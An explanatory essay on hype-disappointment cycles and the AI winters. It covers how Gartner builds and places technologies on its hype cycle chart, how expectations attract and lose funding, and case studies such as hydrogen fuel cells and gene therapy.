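# Hype-disappointment cycles in emerging technologies and the AI winters

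## What are a hype-disappointment cycle and an AI winter?

A hype-disappointment cycle is a pattern in which high expectations for a new technology attract money, talent and press coverage, and then backers leave when the results fall short or come late. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that tries to make machines do tasks that require intelligence in people. Histories of AI usually count two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, and usually explain both as the disappointment phase of a hype-disappointment cycle.

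In everyday English, "hype" is a disparaging word for publicity that sensible people should not have believed. Many scholars use it more neutrally, for a surge of high expectations about a technology that many people share and voice in public, whether or not the expectations later prove true. The neutral sense is more useful because a technology can attract wild promises and still change the world, as the internet did in the late 1990s. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, point out that the word usually also implies that attention and confidence will fall after they have risen, and that somebody is reacting inappropriately. The definition is clearer without these implications. A surge of expectations is then hype while it lasts, and whether a fall follows can be examined case by case.

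These scholars use "expectation" to mean a statement or belief about what a technology will do, and often by when. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004), a background paper for a research workshop in Denmark, lists several kinds, from scenarios of how people would use a device to estimates of its technical and economic potential. Expectations become collective when so many people share them that even doubters must act on them or justify not doing so. A research director may privately doubt hydrogen's prospects, but if every rival firm has a hydrogen programme, she will have to explain to her board why her firm has none.

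Disappointment differs from technical failure, since a technology can improve every year and still disappoint, or fail without disappointing anyone if little was expected of it. A late result may not disappoint either, if backers treat it as a delay and move the date. Borup and Konrad described disappointment as a more or less sudden breakdown, after which expectations that had been gaining strength can no longer motivate people or coordinate their work. They added that expectations may later grow again, with nearly the same content or in a changed form, and that one field can go through several collapses. A "cycle" in this sense may repeat, but recovery is not guaranteed.

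The hydrogen car went through a full hype-disappointment cycle. Its fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity, so the car emits only water. Between 2007 and 2010, the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) funded a study of the technology's ups and downs, which found that fuel cells were one in a series of favoured technologies. In the early 1990s the favourite was the battery car. California required large manufacturers to build a share of zero-emission vehicles or face severe fines, and General Motors and others put electric models on the market. A few years later the battery car had a reputation as a failure. Optimism moved to biofuels and then to fuel cells, which many people expected to reach the market soon. By the end of the study, hopes for fuel cells had cooled and the battery car was back in favour.

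Bakker (2010), in *The car industry and the blow-out of the hydrogen hype*, compared car makers' prototypes with their statements about market entry and concluded that they had inflated the hype, mainly through public statements after 2000 about when the cars would go on sale. Car makers also made much more modest statements, and Bakker thought they might have chosen whichever kind suited them at the time. *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, by Bakker and Budde, describes a hydrogen community that, after about ten years of hype, found it hard to raise research money, especially from private sources, and felt it was suffering for its own earlier overpromising. Battery cars, by contrast, now sell by the million each year, despite their collapse in the 1990s.

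### Consultants and sociologists

Consultants use this pattern to tell clients when to invest. The best-known version belongs to Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, which publishes "hype cycle" charts that it says show the maturity and adoption of technologies. The line on the chart rises from a trigger to a peak, drops into what Gartner calls the "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs again to a plateau.

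Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who introduced the chart in 1995, told Pollock and Williams that it began as a warning to adopters to beware of this pattern (*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, in *After Hype*, 2026). But she also thought the serious threats to a company's survival probably came from moving too late. A company that buys early may pay for a product that does not work, but it may lose ground to competitors if it waits. Gartner sorts clients by their appetite for risk, from aggressive to conservative, and advises them accordingly. Pollock and Williams argue that the message shifted over the years from caution towards opportunity, and that the trough came to look like a good time to act because others had lost interest. That advice only makes sense if a recovery usually follows the trough, so the second half of the curve is the more useful half for a client deciding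 whether to buy.

Sociologists of expectations study why expectations rise and fall and how they affect people in the meantime. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) asked their colleagues to study how people think about the future rather than try to predict it. In their study of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human transplant surgery, they asked how people's hopes had changed over time, how people remembered the old hopes, and how they used those memories when framing new ones. On their account, people use promises about the future to gather resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty in the present. Scholars from innovation studies, economics and sociology had founded an Expectations Network in 2002 to study the same processes.

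Much of this research rests on the idea that expectations can be performative, meaning they change what they describe. If a government believes in the hydrogen car and builds filling stations for it, the car becomes a little more likely, and the belief helps create its own evidence. Likewise, if investors pull out of a field because they expect it to collapse, it may well collapse. A consultant who treats the curve as a forecast has to assume that the forecast doesn't affect the technology, which sociologists doubt.

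Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, made the same distinction between the consultancies' models, which serve investment decisions, and academic work on the force of expectations. They also noted that there was still no theory to explain why the curve takes different shapes in different settings. Some academics have criticized the chart itself more harshly. Bareis and colleagues recall that the technology scholar Arie Rip called it a "folk theory", and they give as reasons its lack of empirical validation, its weak theoretical grounding, and the scientific look it lends to claims about the future.

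The two groups' models also differ in content, though writers on technology often confuse them. The general hype-disappointment cycle ends when support drains away, and it does not cover what happens next. The Gartner curve adds a recovery and a plateau. A technology that boomed, collapsed and disappeared for good would therefore fit the general model but contradict Gartner's, so no amount of evidence of booms and busts can by itself support the Gartner curve.

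### Four quantities that need not move together

Most disputes about hype cycles turn on what exactly went up and came down. There are at least four candidates.

Expectations are what people publicly believe a technology will do. Nobody can measure them directly, so researchers usually count newspaper articles or social media posts. This is a rough proxy, since an article may attack the technology it covers. Money means grants, venture capital and corporate budgets. Research activity means the people working in a field and what they produce, such as papers, patents and conferences. Technical performance is what the technology can actually do, such as how far a car can go on one tank or the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong. Bareis and colleagues list counts of news stories, citations and patent applications among the ways to trace a hype cycle. Counts of news stories measure attention,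 but patents and citations reflect research activity at least as much as hope, so careful studies of the same technology can produce different curves.

The four do not always change together. Grants run for several years, so laboratories may stay busy long after their sponsors have lost confidence. A company may cut its budget for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a recession. Expectations can also differ between sources. The Austrian fuel-cell researchers compared the mass media, science journals, the financial press, professional journals and the policy debate. They found hype in all five, but the strength of the hype and of the disappointment that followed varied.

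Performance behaves differently from the other three, because it seldom goes down. Engineers rarely forget how to build what they built last year. The usual picture of its growth is the S-curve: slow progress at first, then fast progress, then a levelling off as the technology approaches some limit. Writers on innovation use the same shape for adoption, the share of possible users who have taken a technology up. The simplest formula for it is the logistic function,

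P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where P is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, m is the moment at which performance reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the climb is. Take an invented technology with m at ten years and k at 0.5 per year. After five years it stands at about 8 percent of its ceiling, after ten years at 50 percent, and after fifteen at about 92 percent.

Suppose that in year five the newspapers promise a finished product. Investors see a machine that delivers 8 percent of what it eventually will, and they pull out just before it starts to improve rapidly. Expectations collapse even though nothing has gone wrong with the technology. Real technologies don't follow the formula so neatly, and nobody deciding in year five knows L or m. At that stage, a technology whose ceiling is too low to be useful looks much the same as one that is about to improve rapidly.

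A smooth S-curve never turns downward, whereas both models of hype include a fall. The fall in a hype cycle is therefore normally in expectations or money, and only rarely in what the technology can do. When a writer says that a technology "crashed", it helps to check which of the four quantities fell.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is usually defined by a decline in funding and interest, not by research activity or performance, so in principle one can occur while the number of researchers grows and their programs improve. A winter is also only the downturn in a hype-disappointment cycle. To show that AI went through the whole cycle, a historian must show that expectations surged beforehand and that the failure to meet them, rather than an unrelated budget decision, caused the loss of funding.

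Three kinds of AI recur in this history. Symbolic AI uses coded rules to manipulate symbols such as words and logical statements, and it dominated the field until the 1990s. Neural networks, an approach also called connectionism, are systems of simple connected units that learn from data. Today's large language models are neural networks. Expert systems are a type of symbolic AI that applies rules gathered from human specialists in a narrow domain, such as those a technician follows to assemble a computer order from compatible parts. They were symbolic AI's main commercial hope in the 1980s.

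In the standard chronology, AI researchers made bold predictions in the 1960s and received generous public money, much of it from the American military. Critical official reviews followed in the United States and Britain, and by 1974 funding had become hard to find. This first winter lasted until about 1980. Expert systems then attracted large companies, which by 1985 were spending more than a billion dollars on AI. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, and a second winter began that lasted into the 1990s.

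Some authors date the end of the second winter to about 1993 and others to 2000, probably in part because the business press, government budgets and the laboratories recovered in different years. Some chronologies add smaller episodes, such as the end of American support for machine translation after a damning report in 1966. The phrase "AI winter" dates only from 1984, so people applied it to the first winter afterwards, and at least one historian of computing denies that the 1970s had a winter at all. Authors agree that there is a boom at present, which rests on neural networks and gathered speed from about 2012.

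In this account, the history of AI looks like two full hype-disappointment cycles with a third under way, and many writers infer that another winter will come. That forecast depends partly on whether technologies in general follow the pattern, which the history of AI alone cannot show. If only a few technologies rise, fall and recover, the Gartner curve describes only some memorable cases, and a client who buys in the trough is gambling that the technology will recover.

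A pattern can also be common without being inevitable. On a deterministic reading of the model, the stages follow in a fixed order regardless of the technology or what people do. Sociologists' work on performative expectations gives some reason to doubt this, since people who know the curve may act on it and change its course. For AI, it remains to be seen whether expectations, funding, research activity and performance fell at the times usually given, and whether disappointment was the cause.

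## How does Gartner build its curve and place technologies on it?

### Origins

Jackie Fenn drew the Gartner curve in 1995, in her first year at the firm. She came from Logica, a computer services company. According to the author note in Fenn and Raskino's *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, she had worked there on knowledge-based systems (which include expert systems), speech recognition and interactive television. Gartner later used all three as examples of technologies whose hype had run well ahead of their success.

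In an interview for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Fenn's colleague and co-author Mark Raskino described the pattern she saw. Interest and press coverage would rise and then fall, and the technology would often disappear, then start to come back a year or two later. *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026), which draws on interviews with Fenn, reports that the chart began as a one-off research note, and that clients then came up to her at conferences to ask when she would update it. She attributed its appeal to the shape, which people understood without explanation. Ten years later, according to Out-Law's *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005), Gartner was publishing 68 such charts a year, and more than 300 analysts were assessing over 1,600 technologies and trends for them.

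Fenn told Pollock and Williams that she drew the names of the stages from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678). In this religious allegory, a man called Christian travels to the Celestial City by way of places such as the Slough of Despond and the Hill Difficulty. According to Raskino, Fenn was reading *The Lord of the Rings* at the time. Fenn's own account deserves more weight, and Bunyan's place names do sound like her stage names. Both books, like the chart, describe a hard journey that ends in success.

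She also drew on two ideas from economics. Nikolai Kondratiev, a Soviet economist, argued in the 1920s that capitalist economies rise and fall in waves of roughly half a century. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, wrote of "creative destruction", in which new industries grow by destroying old ones. Fenn's curve levels off after a single rise, fall and recovery instead of repeating like Kondratiev's waves, so "cycle" is a slightly odd name for it.

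Howard Fosdick, a computing consultant, had published a similar drawing three years before her in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992). It had two lines over the life of a technology, one for its usefulness to corporate computing departments and one for publicity, which he proposed to measure by counting things like trade press articles and conferences. Publicity came before usefulness. IBM announced its database DB2 in 1983, and coverage was heaviest between then and 1985, but the product became usable only in 1987. By 1990 it dominated its market and the conferences had moved on to other things. Expert systems had a similar history. *Fortune* magazine promised in the mid-1980s that they would change commercial computing by 1990, and they became a useful niche tool as the publicity died down.

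Fosdick admitted that he could not verify his curves with numbers. He has since complained that Gartner adopted his idea, often without crediting him. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a report for Gartner's clients, did mention him in parentheses as one of several people who had noticed that hype precedes maturity. Gartner's curve differs importantly from his because it rises a second time, whereas in Fosdick's examples publicity fades as the technology becomes useful and does not return.

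The dotcom crash made the chart famous. In 1999 another Gartner analyst, Alexander Drobik, used the curve to forecast how e-business would fare. Before the crash, E-Commerce Times' *Years of E-Commerce Boom Or Multi-Year Slump?* reported that he expected a peak in 2000, a quick plunge, a slump from 2001 through 2004, and then a slow recovery led by companies that combined shops with websites. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by the autumn of 2002. Fenn called the episode a "really nice validation" of the chart.

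Gartner deserves credit for publishing a dated forecast in advance, but that forecast is weak evidence for the curve in general. E-Commerce Times mentioned that Wall Street already expected technology shares to fall, and Gartner was making other bold forecasts at the time. Techdirt's *95% to 98% of Dot Coms to Fail in the Next Two Years* mocked the firm for predicting that nearly all dotcoms would fail, only weeks after it had forecast $7 trillion of online trade between businesses by 2004. Both forecasts could have come true if the few survivors did all the trade. Still, a firm that makes many bold forecasts will usually get at least one right.

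The e-business chart was also unusual because it followed one technology through time. Most Gartner charts show where a few dozen technologies stand in a given year. Each technology appears as a dot on the curve, with an estimate of how many years it will take to reach the plateau.

### The five stages and the two curves

Gartner's curve has five stages. The table below lists the signs Linden and Fenn used to recognise each one in 2003, when Gartner still called the first stage the "technology trigger".

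| Stage | Products | Press and suppliers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | Laboratory prototypes | A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity | Almost none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Expensive first versions that need a lot of customising | Coverage and start-ups multiply, then bad press begins | A few aggressive companies run trials |
| Trough of disillusionment | Suppliers improve them in response to early complaints | The media lose interest, and suppliers merge or fail | Under 5 percent of the potential market |
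| Slope of enlightenment | Second and third generations | Suppliers raise money for marketing and sales | Aggressive companies adopt, moderate ones run trials |
| Plateau of productivity | Versions that work "out of the box" | A market grows up for related products and services | About 30 percent of the potential market, and rising |

The plateau is where expectations level off. Linden and Fenn put its start at the point where mainstream adoption surges, so sales are growing fastest just as Gartner's line goes flat. The plateau's height depends on whether the technology turns out to be broadly useful or serves only a niche.

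Technologies also move along the curve at different speeds. Linden and Fenn estimated five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one, and one or two decades for a slow one. By their account, text and instant messaging moved so fast that they skipped the peak and the trough. Raskino later gave a range of ten to thirty years, while Gartner now says that three to five years is often enough.

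Some technologies never reach the plateau. Raskino said that about 40 percent of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually do. Linden and Fenn called a technology a "ghost" if it worked but too few people wanted it, and a "phoenix" if it kept swinging between enthusiasm and disillusionment. They counted AI among the phoenixes, and they listed expert systems among the technologies of the 1980s that had shrunk to niche uses. Gartner's own description therefore allows for outcomes that its curve doesn't show, and only a count of real cases can show how often technologies follow the curve.

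Gartner's curve combines a bell curve of enthusiasm, which rises and then falls, with an S-curve of the technology's performance. Performance is almost flat at first, so enthusiasm accounts for nearly all of the curve's early height. The trough forms when enthusiasm has collapsed and performance is still low. The curve rises again when performance starts to improve quickly, and it reaches its plateau when performance levels off.

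A trough therefore appears only if enthusiasm fades well before the technology's performance improves. If performance improves early, the two curves overlap and the combined line can climb without much of a dip. Linden and Fenn explained their fast technologies the same way, saying that performance took off early.

Gartner's descriptions of the second curve differ. Fenn and Raskino's 2008 book describes it as performance, Raskino described it as adoption in his newspaper interview, and Linden and Fenn attributed the second rise to both. Performance and adoption often grow together, but Gartner's ghosts are technologies that perform well enough and still go unsold.

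Enthusiasm and performance also have no common unit, so adding the two curves requires a rule for converting one into the other. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, a reference page for IT managers, makes this objection and notes that Gartner gives no formula for the combined line.

Gartner eased the problem in 2009 by changing the label on the vertical axis from "visibility" to "expectations". Raskino explained that visibility was only a symptom, and that the axis represents people's belief in the future value of the innovation. A technology in the trough may get plenty of press, all of it bad. Both curves can now contribute to a single quantity, because people expect much of a technology early on out of excitement and later from experience. But expectations are harder to check than visibility, since anyone can count press mentions.

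Heights on the chart also can't be compared across technologies, because Linden and Fenn scaled each technology's height to its own overall importance. Mesh networks, which link wireless devices directly to one another, might get less publicity at their peak than web services got at a quieter stage.

### Advice to buyers

Gartner's official message has hardly changed since the early years. Companies should not invest in a technology because it is fashionable, or ignore it because it has disappointed people. Fenn added in 2005 that a company should evaluate a technology from the start if it fits the company's strategy, and otherwise wait until more research is available.

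Gartner calls aggressive, moderate and conservative companies Types A, B and C. Fenn found that managers could immediately say which type they were, and that some put their product department in Type A and their computing department in B or C. Linden and Fenn advised even Type A companies to adopt only strategically important technologies before the trough. Type B companies would typically start trials on the slope and buy on the plateau, and Type C companies would follow. Types B and C could move earlier if a technology served a key business objective.

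Analysts have interpreted this differently. One told Pollock and Williams that Type B companies should invest on the way up, just before the peak. Another would tell these companies to stay away from anything that early unless it was "absolutely transformational".

Gartner prints a table, the Priority Matrix, beside the chart because a dot's position doesn't show how valuable a technology is. In the AI edition, Gartner (2024) sorted technologies by expected benefit and by years to mainstream adoption. Quantum AI, the use of quantum computers for AI, ranked lowest for benefit.

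Linden and Fenn called the chart an educational tool, most useful for explaining to colleagues why the company's technology planners disagreed with the newspapers. They recommended other methods for deciding which technologies to put first, such as scorecards that rate the options against each other. The text that accompanies Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Workforce Transformation, 2025* (2025) makes a stronger claim, calling a hype cycle an "objective map" of the risks and opportunities of innovation. The legal notice at the foot of the same page describes Gartner's publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

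### How a dot gets its position

Linden and Fenn described placement as a consensus judgement about hype and maturity. On the left of the curve, where nobody knows much about a technology, analysts go mainly by the amount of hype. Further right they rely more on evidence of performance and adoption. A technology can also have several positions at once, depending on its use. In 2003 Linden and Fenn considered speech recognition to be on the slope in call centres but in the trough on desktop computers.

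Raskino listed stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries among the inputs. Analysts interviewed by Pollock and Williams also mentioned financial forecasts, examples of use, Google Trends, and briefings in which suppliers present their products and plans. One of them called the final decision a "judgment call". Gartner says its advice as a whole draws on more than 23,000 supplier briefings and 510,000 client interactions. Much of this information comes from people with something to sell, and one analyst complained that suppliers "are always trying to manipulate you".

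A typical chart has three or four named authors, but a different specialist may be responsible for each dot. The authors have to collect positions from all of these specialists, a job that one author compared to herding cats. An analyst who worked on a chart with about 25 dots said he would be responsible for four or five. He described periodic conference calls in which he had to "haggle" over his placements, and he estimated that 50 or 60 people argue over a chart, or 400 for some charts. Colleagues ask for evidence even where it is hard to find, and they expect the analyst responsible for a dot to be able to defend its position if a client challenges it.

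Arguing over placements helps correct for specialists' tendency to be fond of their subjects. One experienced analyst said that people naturally think the things they study are more advanced than they are, and so move the dots too quickly. Less experienced colleagues felt they had to move them every year. This peer review can restrain an enthusiast, but it cannot test the curve, because analysts argue only about where on the line a dot belongs. An analyst who expects a technology to rise steadily, or to collapse for good, cannot show that on the chart.

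The same analyst said, "We never go backwards." If Gartner has moved a dot too far forward, it leaves the dot there until the market catches up, because moving it back would mean admitting a mistake. Pollock and Williams found that Gartner does not always follow this rule. On its AI chart, it moved edge AI and cloud AI services forward in 2023 and back in 2024. Edge AI runs on local devices such as cameras instead of in a data centre, and cloud AI services are ones developers rent over the internet.

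Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) described the services' drop from the slope to the bottom of the trough. Pollock and Williams say that analysts present such moves as refinements rather than errors. Virtualization Review (2024) quoted a blunter explanation, that cloud AI services "have regressed".

A backward move can mean that buyers were disappointed a second time or that the dot was in the wrong place the year before, and the chart alone cannot show which. If analysts avoid moving dots back, some of the steady left-to-right progress comes from their own practice, which makes following dots from year to year a weaker test of the curve.

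A technology missing from the curve is harder to notice than one in the wrong place. Gartner charts kinds of technology, not individual products, so smartphones would have qualified but the iPhone would not. According to Pollock and Williams, the analysts at first dismissed smartphones and left them off. Trainers at Gartner now tell new analysts to "remember the smartphone". The analyst who described the omission to Pollock and Williams could not remember whether anyone at Gartner had seen how much the devices would matter. The same analyst dated Nokia's N95 phone to around 2000, although it went on sale in 2007, so the details of such recollections need checking.

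Space on the chart is limited, and old entries can crowd out new ones. Videoconferencing, handwriting recognition and speech recognition were on the first chart in 1995 and still there in 2005. Analysts called such entries "perennial favourites", and some analysts had built their reputations on them. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that Gartner now removes a technology after three years at most, to make room for others that clients should know about.

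The limit makes it hard to tell why a technology disappeared from the curve. BigDATAwire's *Why Gartner Dropped Big Data Off the Hype Curve* (2015) recalled that big data, the analysis of very large data sets, had stood near the peak in 2013 and begun to slip in 2014. In 2015 it was gone, and commentators wondered whether the technology had failed to progress. A technology may be missing because it matured or died, because Gartner merged it into another category, or because it reached the time limit.

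### Do buyers and sellers act on the chart?

Pollock and Williams collected several reports of organisations acting on the chart. One informant, who had worked with large American banks, said they spent their innovation budgets on the basis of hype cycle charts. An analyst described clients who compare their own technology with the chart to decide what to drop, what to keep and what to look at next. Another remembered a client complaining that it had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance quickly, and then could not use it. One analyst said that suppliers also speed up or cut back development depending on where a technology stands on the chart. If this happens often, the chart is performative, meaning that it helps shape the market it describes.

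Sellers also use the curve in their marketing. The technology company Broadcom reproduced Gartner's 2024 AI chart and its commentary in a newsletter about its own AI products. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, complains that Bitcoin promoters regularly use the curve to argue that a slump is temporary and recovery is certain.

The interviews are good evidence of how Gartner's analysts work. In *Research Design and Methods*, the appendix to *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams report more than 140 interviews between 2009 and 2024, at least 26 of them with current or former Gartner analysts, and eight internal documents on how the firm makes the chart. Some details still depend on one or two people. For example, the rule against moving backwards and the remark about suppliers adjusting their plans came from the same analyst. The researchers were also close to the trade they studied. Pollock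 won a seat on the board of an association for people who manage suppliers' relations with analysts, which gave him access that few outsiders get.

The evidence on the chart's effects is weaker, because it comes mostly from people who make the chart and have some reason to think it influential. Pollock and Williams spoke to 44 analyst-relations specialists at technology suppliers and to 35 start-ups, but they acknowledge having little contact with the companies that buy technology. The bank story is second-hand and gives no sums, and a bank that cites a chart in its budget may have wanted the technology anyway. In *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, they accept that how far hype has become a tool for making decisions is still an open empirical question. Answering it would require spending records from Gartner's clients before and after a technology moves on the curve, and the same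 records from similar companies that do not subscribe.

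## How do expectations attract money, and how does disappointment drive it away?

Companies can pick up expectations about a technology from Gartner's chart, but also from newspapers, rival firms, government programmes and grant applications. Sociologists have studied how expectations from all these sources move money. Their explanation starts from the problem that new technologies usually need money most before anyone can show that they work.

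### Promises turn into obligations

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argued that a new technology at first has no substance apart from the hopes and visions that shape it. This describes an investor's position quite well, since the investor has no sales figures, often no price, and sometimes no working product to examine. The claim is too strong if taken literally, because a fuel cell produces current whether or not anyone believes in it.

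In *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, a talk on fuel cells, Konrad and Ruef (2007) pointed out that shared expectations help people justify their spending and choose between applications. They can also help organisations coordinate without a contract or common standard, so that a boiler maker, a gas utility and a ministry each start because each expects the others to.

According to *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), people who understand the power of expectations have an incentive to raise them, because high expectations attract funds for the future they prefer, and this often leads to hype. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars, which fill up at ordinary petrol stations, with fuel-cell cars, which need a new network of hydrogen stations. It concludes that developers have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation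 depends on new infrastructure, and that the shape of a hype cycle may therefore depend on how complex the technology is.

Once a promise attracts money, the people who made it are expected to keep it. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip called this the promise-requirement cycle. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) summarises it as a promise that turns into a requirement, which then leads to further promises. Suppose a laboratory tells a ministry that fuel cells could heat houses. The ministry pays, and asks for a prototype of a certain power by a certain date. If the prototype works, the laboratory can promise a heater that ordinary installers can fit, and the next grant will come with stricter targets. If it doesn't work, the laboratory has to explain why.

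A quantum physicist interviewed for *Hype in Science Communication* (2023) worried about the moment, two or three years on, "when we are supposed to give some products" and there are none. The physicist added that scientists might be quite sure in advance that they would have nothing like what they had promised.

Alvial-Palavicino uses the term "umbrella promise" for a broad, open-ended promise that many people share. Specific promises support the umbrella promise when they succeed, and it lends them importance. The FWF-funded Austrian fuel-cell study found links of this kind. Promoters tied the fuel cell to the popular vision of a hydrogen economy, in which hydrogen would carry energy from wind and sunlight to wherever people need it. They tied the hydrogen economy to climate change, scarce resources and air pollution. The researchers concluded that the fuel-cell hype of the late 1990s was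 possible only because of these links. It is hard to prove that the hype could not have happened without them, but the links explain why a ministry with no interest in electrochemistry would care about fuel cells.

The cycle has run longest in computer chips. Moore's law is the expectation that computing power will keep growing while its cost falls. For years an association of semiconductor companies and researchers published forecasts of the next steps, and companies worked to meet them because they expected their suppliers and competitors to do the same. People have predicted the end of Moore's law since the 1960s, and the predicted date has kept moving. Alvial-Palavicino treats this as an extreme case that depends on unusually tight coordination within one industry.

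Most expectations have looser effects, and the word "performative" covers several of them. Alvial-Palavicino separates them using distinctions that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew for economic theories. For example, an agency that quotes a forecast of hydrogen cars is using the forecast. If the agency funds a laboratory as a result, the forecast has had an effect. The forecast has helped to make itself true only if the laboratory brings hydrogen cars closer. A forecast can also make itself less true, for instance when its failure scares off the next round of investors. Most expectations never come true, and Alvial-Palavicino points out that researchers can trace these effects only in hindsight. It is much easier to show that a promise brought in money than to show that it changed what the technology could eventually do.

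### Why a doubter pays

Much of the money comes from people who don't quite believe the promise. Ruef and Markard (2005), writing about fuel cells in German-speaking countries, observed that a shared expectation can be strong enough to draw in people who are not personally convinced, because they follow what others do. Konrad and Ruef gave four reasons why organisations go along with an expectation. Some see real potential in the technology. Others can join without believing in it, because they are adapting to what looks inevitable, hope to profit from other people's work, or want the image that comes with taking part.

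A little arithmetic shows how a sceptic can reasonably invest. Take again the research director who doubts hydrogen while all her rivals have programmes, and suppose that she gives hydrogen cars a 5 percent chance of success. Being left without them would cost the company 100 million euros, and a research programme costs 10 million. On the technology alone she should stay out, because 5 percent of 100 million is only 5 million. But staying out would also bring awkward questions from the board and a falling share price, a cost she puts at 8 million. She invests if

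pL + B > C,

where p is the chance of success, L the loss from being left behind, B the cost of being the only one without a programme, and C the cost of the programme. Here the left side comes to 13 million and the right side to 10 million, so she invests. Suppose three rivals now close their programmes. Nobody asks her awkward questions any more, B falls to zero, and she closes hers too. Her opinion of hydrogen has been the same throughout.

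Venture capitalists, according to Alvial-Palavicino, respond both to the technology and to what they expect other investors to do, and they plan their exit when they see opportunists arrive. A technology's core developers tend to stay committed through a disappointment, while others join and leave as expectations rise and fall. The money a boom adds therefore probably comes mostly from investors who are likely to leave after a disappointment.

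Hype may also take money from other research. Another of the quantum physicists feared that it would send funds to the small part of the community doing fashionable work and leave the rest with none. Ruef and Markard reported a similar complaint among energy specialists, who thought enthusiasm for fuel cells was diverting attention and resources from other equally efficient ways of producing heat and power together. Counting papers or grants only in the hyped field would therefore overstate how much extra research the hype had funded.

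### Why bad results count for little at first

A failed project often doesn't lower expectations, so a technology that doesn't work may not lose support gradually. Konrad (2006) explained why in a study of electronic commerce and interactive television, a set of plans from the 1990s for letting viewers shop and order films through their sets. She distinguished collective expectations about a technology from the expectations within a particular project. People start a pilot project partly to find out whether the collective expectation is right, but the results are open to interpretation, and people interpret them in the light of that same expectation.

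If few households buy anything in a trial of interactive television, viewers may not want to shop from the sofa, or the catalogue may have been dull, the equipment slow, or the town too small. While everybody expects interactive television to succeed, flaws in the trial seem the more sensible explanation, and the company plans a better trial. Sometimes the company is right, since early versions of successful products often fail because of such flaws.

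Newspapers treated fuel cells in the same way. Ruef and Markard found that several manufacturers missed the market launch they had forecast for 2001, but the press did not hold this against them and kept reporting that success was close.

Konrad explained sudden changes of mood by the interaction between the two levels. Every excuse for a disappointing project depends on the collective expectation to make it plausible, so the excuses fail together. Once enough people doubt the technology, the trials they had explained away as delays look like a string of failures, even without new results. Her evidence is case studies of two technologies that had been through a boom and a disappointment. These can show how the excuses work, but not how often similar excuses hold until the technology succeeds.

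*Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) models the social side of the hype cycle separately from the maturing of the technology, and describes how unmet expectations can trigger rapid collective disillusionment. A much cruder, hypothetical model shows why the size of the bad news can matter so little. Ten funders support a field and watch one another. One will leave after a single bad result, another once one colleague has left, another once two have left, and so on up to the most patient, who will leave once the other nine have. A single bad result therefore causes all ten to leave.

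If a contract keeps the second funder in place until two others have left, the bad result still drives out the most nervous funder. But the next two funders both need to see two departures and have seen only one, so the remaining nine all stay. This group is almost identical to the one without the contract, and a survey of both groups' confidence beforehand would have found hardly any difference. The timing of a withdrawal is therefore very difficult to predict, and a few binding commitments may do more for a field than a lot of general goodwill.

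### Internet telephony, gene therapy and superconductors

If withdrawal depends on such details, different technologies should have different curves. Van Lente and colleagues tested this by comparing three technologies that differed in kind and in the setting where people would use them.

Internet telephony sends phone calls over the internet as data. In Gartner's *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, Fenn (2002) wrote that it had long been in the trough of disillusionment but was finally moving up because companies were installing it. Buyers could judge it fairly easily by making a call and checking the phone bill.

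Gene therapy treats disease by altering the genes in a patient's cells. Its developers need years of clinical trials and the approval of regulators, so outsiders depend on expert opinion for a long time. Many people later thought that scientists had oversold it in the early 1990s. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication* compared British, Danish and German texts from the period and showed that over-optimism was much stronger in some places than in others, although doctors in all three countries were looking at the same science. The sociologist Brown, writing about biotechnology more broadly, said that people in the life sciences seem to be thrown constantly between hype and disappointment, but conceded that this picture might be exaggerated.

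High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that are very cold, but much warmer than earlier superconductors required. Alvial-Palavicino notes that their hype in the 1980s was very sharp and short, whereas fuel cells have been through several cycles of hype and disappointment without losing all their credibility.

Van Lente and colleagues concluded that hype patterns vary a lot, and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. Gene therapy shows how this might work. A failed trial disappoints people who hoped for one particular treatment, but the broader hope of correcting inherited diseases at their source can survive and justify the next trial. A field whose broad hope rests on a single product has no such hope left when the product fails.

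Hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and superconductors followed different curves, which is enough to refute the idea that all hype has one shape. But the technologies differ in almost every way, so three cases are too few to show which of those differences shaped the curves. Fuel cells are more useful for that purpose, because researchers have followed the same technology through newspapers, conferences, public budgets and company projects.

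### Did the money for fuel cells follow the headlines?

Ruef and Markard studied stationary fuel cells, which sit in a building and turn natural gas or hydrogen into electricity and heat. They counted articles on fuel cells in national German-language newspapers from 1994 to 2004. The newspapers had hardly mentioned them in the early 1990s. Coverage rose markedly from 1997, peaked in 2001 and then collapsed.

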